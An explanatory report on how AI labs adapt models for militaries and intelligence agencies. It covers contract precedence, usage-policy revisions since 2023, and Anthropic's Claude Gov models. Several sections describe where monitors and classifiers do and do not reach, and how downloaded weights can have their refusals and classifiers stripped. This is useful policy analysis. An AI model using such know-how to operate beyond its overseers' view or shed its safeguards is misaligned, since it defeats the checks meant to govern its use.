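# How frontier AI labs let militaries and governments customize their models: contracts, usage rules and safeguards since 2023

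## How a model is adapted for a government and which documents set the terms

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, build the most capable AI models. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. The labs sell these models to the public, businesses and governments, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. A government often gets something different from what the public gets. The model may refuse fewer requests or run on computers that the lab cannot access, or the contract may permit uses that the lab forbids to everyone else. Customization means any change made for one customer to a model's training, refusals, instructions, filters or permitted uses.

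U.S. intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. In May 2026 the department, which the administration now calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, which hold secret information and have no link to the public internet.

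Governments and labs keep much of the contract text secret, so outsiders rely on signed documents, companies' own accounts, court records and the press. Facts that neither side disputed in court are about the most reliable evidence available. A company's account of its own secret contract is less reliable, because the company chose which parts to describe.

### What can change in a model

The lowest level of customization changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that a lab sets during training and that determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's material, alters them. Normally only the lab can do this, because only it holds the numbers, but it can let a customer steer the process. Under the federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, published by the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic may let an agency fine-tune a model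 with its own data. That text is a template with blank signature lines, so a given agency may have signed something else. An outsider would struggle to notice such a change, because the numbers mean almost nothing to a human reader and comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompts requires access to the government's version. People inside the government can do better, since cloud companies and the Defense Department test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally. Anthropic does not supervise those tests.

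Training also determines what a model refuses, but refusals matter enough to treat as a separate layer. In an appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington that Claude Gov, its line of models for national security customers, handles classified material that a standard Claude model might refuse to work with. Users notice this layer most easily because refusals appear on the screen. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Anyone with access to a model can measure its refusal rate, the share of requests it declines, by sending a fixed set of requests and counting the refusals, but outsiders have access only to the public version.

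Standing instructions are much easier to change. Before a user types anything, the model usually receives a system prompt, a block of text from whoever built the application, which could be the lab, a contractor or the agency's own staff. It might tell the model what role to play, what format to use and which subjects to avoid. Writing a new version takes minutes and requires no further training of the model, and the user often never sees it. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the US government, drafted a contract clause for AI that counted system prompts written for the government as data the government would own. This is according to the passages in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a submission from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers.

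Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and can flag or block them. Whoever runs the servers controls the classifiers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the safeguards on commercial Claude detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and sometimes step in; on Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot affect what the model does. Users notice when a request is blocked, but nobody outside the operator can tell when a silent flag is raised or removed. Governments are not the only customers who can get adjusted filters. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* invites customers in areas such as cybersecurity to apply for them.

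The last layer is the list of uses that the contract allows, which the lab and the customer can change by agreement without altering any software. Outsiders find out if someone publishes the text, leaks it or sues over it. Because this layer is independent of the others, a model may refuse work that the contract allows or do work that it forbids. The second case is more worrying. For Claude, the court found that the usage policy for Defense Department work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

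### Where the model runs

How much a lab can see and control depends mostly on whose computers hold the model.

| Where the model runs | What the lab can log | What the lab can update | Whether the lab can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own servers | Requests and answers, as far as the contract permits | Model, instructions and classifiers, at any time | Yes |
| A cloud company's government region | Usually volume of use, without content | New versions, through the cloud company | Only with the cloud company's cooperation |
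| A classified network run by a contractor | Nothing, unless the agreement provides for it | A replacement model, which the government tests first | No, unless the agreement provides for it |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | A new release, which the holder can ignore | No |

A lab can use every enforcement tool when its model runs on its own servers. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a dedicated team monitors for violations and may warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access.

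A government region is a set of data centers that a cloud company reserves for public agencies. The lab supplies the model and the cloud company runs it. In the Carahsoft text, Anthropic tells federal customers that it has no access to their content when they use its technology on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic (2024) explained in its terms for Google's cloud that it would receive usage data, such as notices about volume, to check compliance. Volume data might reveal an unusual surge, but not whether an agency had used the model to follow someone. To find that out, Anthropic would have to ask the agency, which the Carahsoft text obliges to cooperate with reasonable questions about its use. These are general terms for the two clouds, and a negotiated government agreement could let the lab see more or less.

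Classified networks have been the most disputed case. Claude ran on them inside Maven, a toolkit from the defense contractor Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ended when it handed over the model. After that the model is static, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Because Anthropic cannot send a patch, it has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after the government tests it.

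OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for a classified network. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs a "safety stack" of safeguards around the model, including classifiers that it updates, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. If this description is accurate, OpenAI keeps much of the control a lab has on its own servers. However, the contract passages quoted there deal with permitted uses, so only the company's own account supports its claim to control the safety stack.

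Developers have the least control over open-weight models, whose parameters (also called weights) anybody can download, run and retrain. Whoever downloads one can train away its refusals and run it without the classifiers. A license may still restrict use, but the developer cannot see a breach. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, said in May 2026 that bringing open-source suppliers onto classified networks was a new effort for the department, Breaking Defense reported.

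Announcements about these deployments often mention Impact Levels, the Defense Department's grades for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines the lower grades.

- Impact Level 5 is for unclassified information that needs strong protection, including unclassified data from national security systems, under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025).
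- Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, on infrastructure that the cloud company must keep separate from everything else it runs.
- Impact Level 7 is what Breaking Defense calls "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and it has no entry in the DISA guide, which stops at secret.

The grades concern data protection, so a high Impact Level is not evidence of what a model will refuse or what the contract allows.

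### Which document prevails

A lab's usage policy is its published rules on what customers may do with its models. The contract a customer signs usually incorporates that policy, sometimes with a government exception, a term that permits something the public policy forbids. An amendment is a later change to the contract. Agencies often buy through an intermediary, so a reseller's or contractor's contract may also apply.

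When these documents conflict, the federal contract's order of precedence determines which one prevails. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), a standard clause for buying commercial products, ranks the schedule of supplies and services, which describes what the government is buying, first. Several standard paragraphs on matters such as payment and disputes rank second, and a clause that carries requirements from statutes and executive orders ranks third. The supplier's own agreement ranks fourth, along with any usage policy that forms part of it.

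GSA also rewrites the supplier's agreement automatically, which limits how the supplier can enforce its terms. Anthropic's public policy lets the company suspend a customer it suspects of a violation. Under the GSA clause, a supplier may not suspend or end the government's rights on its own "except as allowed by this contract". A supplier that believes an agency has broken the terms must bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, the statute for disputes over federal contracts, and keep supplying the service in the meantime. One passage in the Carahsoft text lets Anthropic cut off an agency immediately for a breach, "as permitted by applicable law", but another commits it to keep performing until the dispute is over. The two are hard to reconcile, and the more likely reading is that the agency keeps its access during the dispute. Anthropic has a clearer right to suspend the service temporarily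 if the service is attacked or at risk.

A lab can change the usage policy on its website at any time, but under the GSA clause a change that affects the government's rights, raises its prices or lowers the level of service needs both sides' agreement. Under the Carahsoft text, a new usage policy generally does not apply to an order already under way unless the agency buys more services during it. An agency may therefore be bound by different rules from those currently on the lab's website. Contracts can also change after their terms are published. OpenAI published terms of its Defense Department agreement on February 28, 2026, but announced additional language on domestic surveillance on March 2, so the February text is incomplete.

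Intermediaries add a further problem, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. GSA's first draft of the AI clause, the March 2026 *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, would have prevailed over the contractor's terms and those of any "service provider", a company that supplies the AI without being a party to the contract. The June draft again put the clause in the top tier. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a reseller or integrator often cannot make a model's developer comply, and so would be promising things outside its control. The coalition represents sellers, who would like less liability, but the difficulty is real, because the government's remedy is against the reseller if the developer has signed nothing with the government.

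GSA went ahead with the clause on October 1, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency issued it as a deviation, which contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the clause includes some changes industry had requested and took effect on October 19. A separate proposal would change the general clause for commercial purchases across the government. BSA, a trade association for software companies, complained that this proposal would place an unspecified set of other contract clauses above the supplier's license terms.

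All this applies to ordinary commercial purchasing. The Defense Department's prototype agreements with the labs are "other transactions", a type of contract exempt from many of the ordinary rules, so the parties have more freedom to write their own ranking.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an analyst at a US intelligence agency asks Claude for a one-page summary of sixty intercepted messages between two suspected arms dealers abroad.

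Anthropic's public usage policy forbids customers to track people without their consent by monitoring their communications, and the ban extends to analyzing messages collected earlier. But the policy also allows contracts that adjust these limits to a government customer's mission, and Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies. The same request to analyze intercepted messages could therefore be allowed at a selected agency and forbidden at another. If the contract instead allowed "any lawful use", permission would depend on whether the interception and the analysis were legal.

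Then the application adds its standing instructions, which the analyst probably never sees. A contractor might have written that users hold security clearances, that every claim in a summary must cite a message number, and that the model should not guess at identities.

A classifier that scores prompts might flag or block a request on Anthropic's own servers. On Claude Gov, the monitor records the score and the request goes through regardless.

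Standard Claude might refuse to summarize classified material, and the analyst would know at once. Because of its training, Claude Gov should produce the summary. If further training had made the model tend to skip certain kinds of message, the analyst might not notice that number thirty-one was missing unless they read all sixty.

If the two men were Americans living in Ohio, the foreign intelligence exception would no longer seem to fit. But the model has only the text it is given, so it could not detect this unless the messages mentioned Ohio. The monitor on Claude Gov cannot stop the request, and Anthropic cannot see it, so any check would have to come from the agency's own lawyers, supervisors and logs. The same would be true if the agency ran downloaded weights, except that it could also have removed the model's refusals. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, the company's classifiers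 and cleared staff might catch the request if they can see enough of it to recognize what it is.

### Four questions for any agreement

The agreements between labs and governments differ a good deal in wording, but the same four questions apply to each of them.

- What may the parties customize? An agreement that only widens the permitted uses is a different thing from one that also changes the model's training or its classifiers.
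- Who monitors use? It could be the lab, the cloud company, a contractor or the agency itself, and a log is of little use to a party that cannot read it.
- Which safeguards stay? Some sit in the model or the software around it, and others exist only on paper.
- What happens if someone breaks the terms? The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, with no breach at all, as Anthropic pointed out in its appeal brief. A lab may have a right to terminate, as OpenAI says it does, but it first has to find out about the breach.

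## Changes to the labs' public usage rules since 2023

A government's contract with a lab usually starts from the lab's public rules, which are dated and so easy to compare over time. Since 2023, OpenAI has removed a ban on military use from its rules, and Google has removed a pledge not to build weapons. Meta has kept a military ban in its license but exempts the US government and some allies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not mention government customers in its rules.

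### OpenAI's military ban and its successors

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, listing "military and warfare" as an example. OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the change two days later. OpenAI has revised the wording several times since, most recently in its *Usage policies* (2025) and the current *Usage policies* (2026).

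| In force | Key wording |
|---|---|
| Until January 10, 2024 | Bans "weapons development" and "military and warfare" |
| From January 10, 2024 | Bans using the service to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example |
| From October 29, 2025 | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", and bans "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" |
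| From November 20, 2026 | Keeps the weapons ban, adds law enforcement to the uses that need approval, and allows exceptions for "OpenAI-approved use" |

There was also a revision in January 2025, which OpenAI's changelog describes only as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws".

OpenAI first explained the 2024 change as a matter of readability. Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The company told Army Technology it was unclear whether the old rule on "military" use would have allowed this work. The second explanation is more convincing, because the phrase "military and warfare" was already easy to understand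 and a company that wanted defense customers had to remove it.

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy emphasized compliance with the law, whereas the old one had clearly ruled out military work. This slightly overstates the change, because the new policy still banned developing or using weapons even where the law allowed it. Felix confirmed that the ban applied to the military. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, kept closer to the policy's wording. Suchman thought that replacing "warfare" with "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing a weapon, narrowly defined. Suchman also thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it.

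Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the 2024 text allowed the military to use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data or to write software. Some military use had probably already begun. The Intercept found custom ChatGPT bots, which suggested that US personnel were using the tool for paperwork, and in 2023 OpenAI would not tell the outlet whether it would enforce the old ban.

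By October 2025, OpenAI's policy was more explicit about weapons. It named conventional weapons and covered buying weapons as well as developing and using them. It was also more open to governments, because it banned national security work only where OpenAI had not approved it, which let the company decide agency by agency. The November 2026 version is stricter for police forces, at least on paper, because they now need approval too. It also requires human review before a model automates high-stakes "actions", whereas the 2025 text covered only "decisions".

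OpenAI's most important addition in 2026 is the passage on approved uses, which says it may exempt a particular partner from "certain restrictions" after considering who the partner is, what it wants to do and which safeguards apply. OpenAI explains that some prohibited uses benefit society if there are appropriate safeguards, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as an example. Anthropic's policy has a comparable clause for governments. OpenAI does not list the restrictions it is willing to lift. This leaves open whether an exemption could cover monitoring or profiling people without their authorization, which its privacy rules forbid and which is much of what an intelligence agency does. A few rules, including one against real-time biometric identification in public spaces, appear under the words "you may never use our services for", and it is unclear whether an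 exemption can override them.

Approved customers must still follow the national security principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the democratic process should settle most of the big questions about AI in government, and that companies should inform those decisions but not make them alone. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the drafting process.

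The definitions still allow a lot. OpenAI describes the domestic surveillance it rejects partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, so a program with legal authority and some limits might be acceptable. The definition does not cover spying on foreigners abroad. For the use of force, OpenAI does not require a human decision on "every discrete system action". It can be enough for people to decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long. Targeting work gets "heightened scrutiny" but is not excluded. OpenAI does not exclude offensive operations either, because it says the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose.

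OpenAI could therefore approve a system that helps select targets, even though its general rules still ban the use of weapons. The company expects its decisions on individual cases to form a kind of "case law". It has promised to share what it learns with its own staff, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but has not promised to share it with the public.

### Google's weapons and surveillance pledges

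In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and in June published a set of AI principles. The principles described what Google itself would "not design or deploy", unlike OpenAI's usage policy, which restricts customers.

Google listed four kinds of technology it would not build: weapons and anything else meant mainly to injure people or directly help injure them; surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"; technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights; and technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google never ruled out military customers, and in the same post it promised more work with armed forces on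 cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the entries on weapons and surveillance. The other two remain in a softer form. Google's *Our AI Principles*, as they stood in December 2025, favor projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" and call for human oversight in line with international law and human rights. The 2018 text would have required Google to turn down a weapons project however useful it was, but Google can now decide for itself whether a weapon's benefits outweigh its risks, as it does for any other product.

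Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks, and that countries were competing for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". They did not mention that Google had removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

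Google's revised AI principles, like the 2018 version, consider whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or can use widely available technology. A model retrained for an army should presumably get closer review than the ordinary Gemini, Google's main model, but Google set no threshold.

In his office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the closest Google's post came to acknowledging the change was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, called the revision a broken promise and pointed to reporting that the new language would allow work on weapons and surveillance. The critics are right about the text, which excludes neither. But the loss on surveillance is smaller than the loss on weapons, because countries disagree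 about which surveillance norms are "internationally accepted" and Google was always the judge of whether a product violated them.

Google's rules for customers are in a separate document, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (Google, 2024), which the company last changed in December 2024 and still had in place in August 2026. It bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent and generating content that facilitates violence, but it does not mention weapons or armed forces. Google may make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". An intelligence agency would need such an exception or a contract with different terms, such as Google's 2026 agreement for classified networks, which allows "any lawful purpose" according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

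### xAI's policy

xAI has changed its name more than its rules on weapons. It became SpaceXAI, a unit of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In October 2026 Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported. The current acceptable use policy from SpaceXSI (2026), in effect since August 14, bans developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". xAI (2025) used exactly the same words in January 2025. Neither version mentions conventional weapons, armed forces or government customers.

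The company rewrote much of the rest of the policy. The 2026 version lists far more illegal activities than the 2025 version, with new bans including building competing models, forging documents and digitally undressing real people. Few of the edits are relevant to government work. The company dropped "spying" from a list of banned activities but kept "espionage", and it added a ban on high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety or rights. Users now need "official written consent" to get around the model's safeguards, where the 2025 text required an "official blessing". The company gave only a general reason for revising the policy, saying that its rules will evolve with the service and the people who use it.

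Taken literally, xAI's policy would rule out a good deal of government work. It applies to "anyone using our Service" and forbids espionage, destroying property and critically harming human life, so a spy agency could not use xAI's model, Grok, to spy, nor could an air force use it to plan a strike. Yet xAI signed a prototype agreement with the Defense Department in July 2025 and later agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. Probably neither side expects the consumer rules to apply there. It is less clear whether a private company could use Grok to design an ordinary missile. The ban on named weapons does not cover this, but the broader ban on harming people might.

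### Meta's Llama license

Meta's rules on military use are the strictest of the four, and they have barely changed. Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model, in July 2023 under the *Llama 2 Community License* (2023), which requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for materials that fall under US arms export rules. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3 and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) contain the same ban. By 2025, Meta had also added references to US laws on biological and chemical weapons and a ban on removing the model's safety measures.

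In November 2024 Meta nevertheless opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* named Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business among the partners and called this a significant change from the existing policy. Meta presented it as support for the agencies' work and gave fairly mundane examples. Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to generate code and analyze data. In September 2025 Meta extended the offer to allied governments in Europe and Asia and to NATO and EU institutions.

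The Llama 4 policy still contains the ban, so the permission must come from outside the published license. As the model's owner, Meta can legally waive its own terms for whomever it likes. But a Lockheed Martin engineer who read only the license would conclude that using Llama on a fighter jet was forbidden. The license also doesn't show which agencies have a waiver, or whether Meta attached conditions such as a ban on targeting.

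### Why nobody can police downloaded weights

Militaries that lack Meta's permission can use Llama anyway. Chinese researchers with reported ties to the People's Liberation Army, China's military, fine-tuned Llama 2 to build a chatbot for analyzing military data and supporting operational decisions, according to heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*, which drew on Reuters reporting. Heise doubted that the chatbot was very powerful. The project became public because the researchers described it in their own papers, and Meta would probably never have known about it otherwise.

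A lab can enforce its usage rules much more easily when it runs the model on its own servers, because every request comes through a customer's account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse. TechSpot's *OpenAI caught Chinese users developing social media surveillance* reported that OpenAI had found a group of ChatGPT accounts writing sales pitches and debugging code for a surveillance tool that would report on protests in the West to Chinese security services. OpenAI banned the accounts, but it couldn't stop the tool itself, which ran on other companies' models.

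A defense ministry that downloads Llama gets files containing the model's parameters, which it can run on its own computers with ordinary software and no connection to Meta. Meta therefore does not see the prompts or answers, or learn how many people use the model. As with any open-weight model, the ministry can remove the classifiers and refusals. Meta can refuse to supply the next version, but it cannot take back the existing copy, which will keep working and which the ministry can pass to anyone else.

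Meta can enforce the license only through the courts. It would have to discover the breach, identify who was responsible and find a court with power over them. The People's Liberation Army has very little reason to worry about a lawsuit, but an American defense contractor does, which may be why Meta's permission was worth having.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, raise the same issue. OpenAI has even less to enforce with these models because it published them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not restrict military use. Its main policy applies to the "use of OpenAI services", which does not include running a copy on an army's own computers. OpenAI requires police departments to get approval before using ChatGPT, but it cannot require anything similar of an army that downloads gpt-oss.

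### How much a public policy reveals about government use

Contracts can override public policies, so some critics think the policies are almost useless as a guide to what governments do. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, made a version of this argument in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The outlet had sued to obtain more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, on the Defense Department's contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Goodfriend thought the documents showed how illusory the labs' stated values were, since labs that claimed firm red lines on autonomous weapons had earlier signed contracts to work on "autonomous systems".

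That phrase is weak evidence because it comes from a list of areas in which the department hoped to refine the models, and an autonomous system could be an armed drone or a program that reorders spare parts. The contract language that OpenAI published in February 2026 is better evidence. The Defense Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to some limits, according to the text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. OpenAI's public policy at the time banned developing and using weapons, both of which are lawful for an army. Anyone who relied on the policy alone would have misunderstood what the department could do.

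When OpenAI announced that agreement, it criticized other labs for relying primarily on usage policies as safeguards in national security work, and claimed that its own approach gave better protection. OpenAI was defending a controversial deal at a rival's expense, so the comparison deserves some suspicion. But its general point about the weakness of usage policies is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy for Claude on the Defense Department.

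Still, the argument does not apply to all government use. Many public employees use ordinary commercial products under ordinary terms, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with Claude. OpenAI's services agreement, its standard contract for businesses, forbids uses that violate OpenAI's policies. An agency that signs it without negotiating is bound by the public rules, although federal purchasing law may limit how OpenAI can enforce them.

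The policies may also affect how a model behaves. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) pointed out that many developers train their models to avoid answers that would violate their use policies. A government that buys a lab's standard model therefore also gets its refusals, even if the contract permits more. This probably matters less for military work than for other subjects. The examples Stanford CRFM quoted of risks Meta said it trained Llama 2 to avoid were crime, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice. These match much of Llama 2's use policy but do not include military work, which the policy banned outright.

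Changes to a lab's usage rules can be an early sign of military work. OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024, saying it wanted to be able to discuss national security work. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and cited national security among its reasons. These revisions gave good grounds to expect the prototype agreements that both companies signed with the Defense Department in July 2025. However, xAI signed an agreement that same month without having had a military ban to remove, and Meta allowed the US military to use its models without changing the text of its license.

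Under OpenAI's latest policy, "all customers and uses must comply" with the rules on domestic surveillance, human judgment and evading oversight, including customers with an exemption. This gives outsiders a more definite standard to check contracts against. If a contract that allows less human control than the policy requires leaks or comes out in court, OpenAI will not be able to reply that the public rules were never meant for governments.

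## Anthropic's government exceptions and the Claude Gov models

Anthropic had a written exception for governments by June 2024, more than a year before OpenAI's public policy mentioned approval for national security work. Anthropic has since trained separate models for national security agencies, and these models run on networks that the company cannot access.

### The exception clause

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the policy's restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. The contract's restrictions and applicable safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The current wording is identical to the June 2024 wording.

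The reference to legal authorities suggests that an agency cannot get permission for something the law does not let it do. Anthropic decides nearly everything else. The clause allows exceptions to any restriction, doesn't require outside review or public notice, and isn't limited to US agencies.

An army needs an exception to Anthropic's usage policy for most of what it does in the field. The June 2024 policy banned battlefield management applications and the design or production of weapons. It also banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", apart from back-office work and analyzing data to find missing people. The current policy is more detailed about weapons and names software for targeting and fire control. It replaces the general ban on law enforcement uses with a list of forbidden functions, such as suggesting whom to investigate or arrest, and expressly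 allows law enforcement agencies to do legal research.

### What the exceptions allowed in 2024 and 2026

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies, and described its exceptions for government use. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. These are among the most appealing uses of foreign intelligence, but the permission was broader, and even analysis that identifies a sabotage network may help others bomb it.

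Anthropic kept all its other restrictions, and specifically mentioned those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a level in its framework for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, so extending them to a more dangerous model would have needed a new decision.

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department were considerably looser, according to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

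| Use | Selected agencies, June 2024 | Defense Department work, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Allowed if legally authorized | Allowed |
| Intelligence collection | Not among the exceptions | Some collection allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations banned | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Design and use banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned; other limits not public |
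| Mass surveillance of Americans | Covered by the general ban on tracking people | Banned |

The court did not say when Anthropic agreed to each change. It is also unclear whether Anthropic lifted its ban on malicious cyber operations for the department or never considered an authorized military operation malicious. Anthropic has meanwhile added a section to its public policy that specifies which computer and network attacks it forbids, so ordinary customers now face more explicit rules on hacking than in 2024.

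Anthropic calls the two surviving bans its red lines. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Defense Department, Anthropic asserted that its usage policy had always, "by its terms", prohibited lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and mass surveillance of Americans. The June 2024 policy contains neither phrase. Its broader bans on battlefield management and on tracking people without consent would have prohibited much of the same conduct, but a contract that lifts a broad ban needs to state separately whatever remains forbidden. According to the court, the usage policy for Defense Department work always stated what remained forbidden.

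### The 2025 dispute over law enforcement

The exceptions covered foreign intelligence, and in 2025 Anthropic refused to extend them to domestic surveillance. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that the company had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies who wanted permission for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's rules limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude, because those agencies conduct surveillance.

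The account came from two anonymous senior Trump administration officials, and Anthropic declined to comment. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons and of choosing vague terms so it could interpret them broadly. One objected that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The refusals caused practical problems for contractors because, the officials said, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

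The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Albergotti pointed out that Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context. OpenAI's policy banned only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that legally authorized monitoring was acceptable. The charge of political bias is weaker, because the officials gave no example of Anthropic granting one agency what it had refused another, and Anthropic's June 2024 policy, written under the previous administration, had already banned nearly all police use.

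Albergotti also objected more generally that software companies don't normally supervise their customers. An agency that buys Microsoft Office can use Excel to track weapons or pencils. But Excel cannot read a million people's messages and pick out the ones who seem suspicious. Anthropic later argued in its complaint that AI allows surveillance at a speed and scale that Congress did not imagine when it wrote the existing laws. If so, requiring only that surveillance be legal protects people less than it used to. The officials' best reply is that elected legislators, rather than a company, should fix an outdated law.

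### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

A looser contract does not make a model more willing to do the work, so Anthropic also changed the model. It announced the result in June 2025, in Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), and limited access to people working in classified environments. The Defense Department had by then been using the models for about three months. Anthropic listed four improvements:

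- fewer refusals when the model works with classified information
- a better understanding of intelligence and defense documents
- greater proficiency in languages and dialects that matter to national security
- better interpretation of cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis

Anthropic's complaint describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude", so Anthropic did more than write new instructions for the standard model. The complaint also gives a broader account of the refusals than the announcement did, stating that Claude Gov was less prone to refuse requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, including requests about military operations and threat analysis. Helping with a military operation is a larger departure from the public version than reading a secret document. Anthropic has not published a refusal rate for either kind of request.

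The announcement also included no test results. Anthropic wrote only that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Claude Gov's results on refusals presumably differed from those of other Claude models, since Anthropic had set out to change how often it refused. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training also made Claude Gov more willing to help with things that no agency had asked for.

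According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud companies and the Defense Department test each new model before deployment by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic told the court in its complaint that in 2024 it became the first frontier lab to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a top secret environment. The results of these tests are not public.

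Anthropic delivers the models through other companies. In November 2024 it partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon provides the cloud, and Palantir builds Claude into software that analysts and commanders use. The court found that the partners whose platforms the department uses had agreed to Anthropic's special usage policy. So when department staff used Claude inside Palantir's software, the promise to respect Anthropic's limits came at least partly from a contractor. Anthropic's first direct agreement with the department followed in July 2025.

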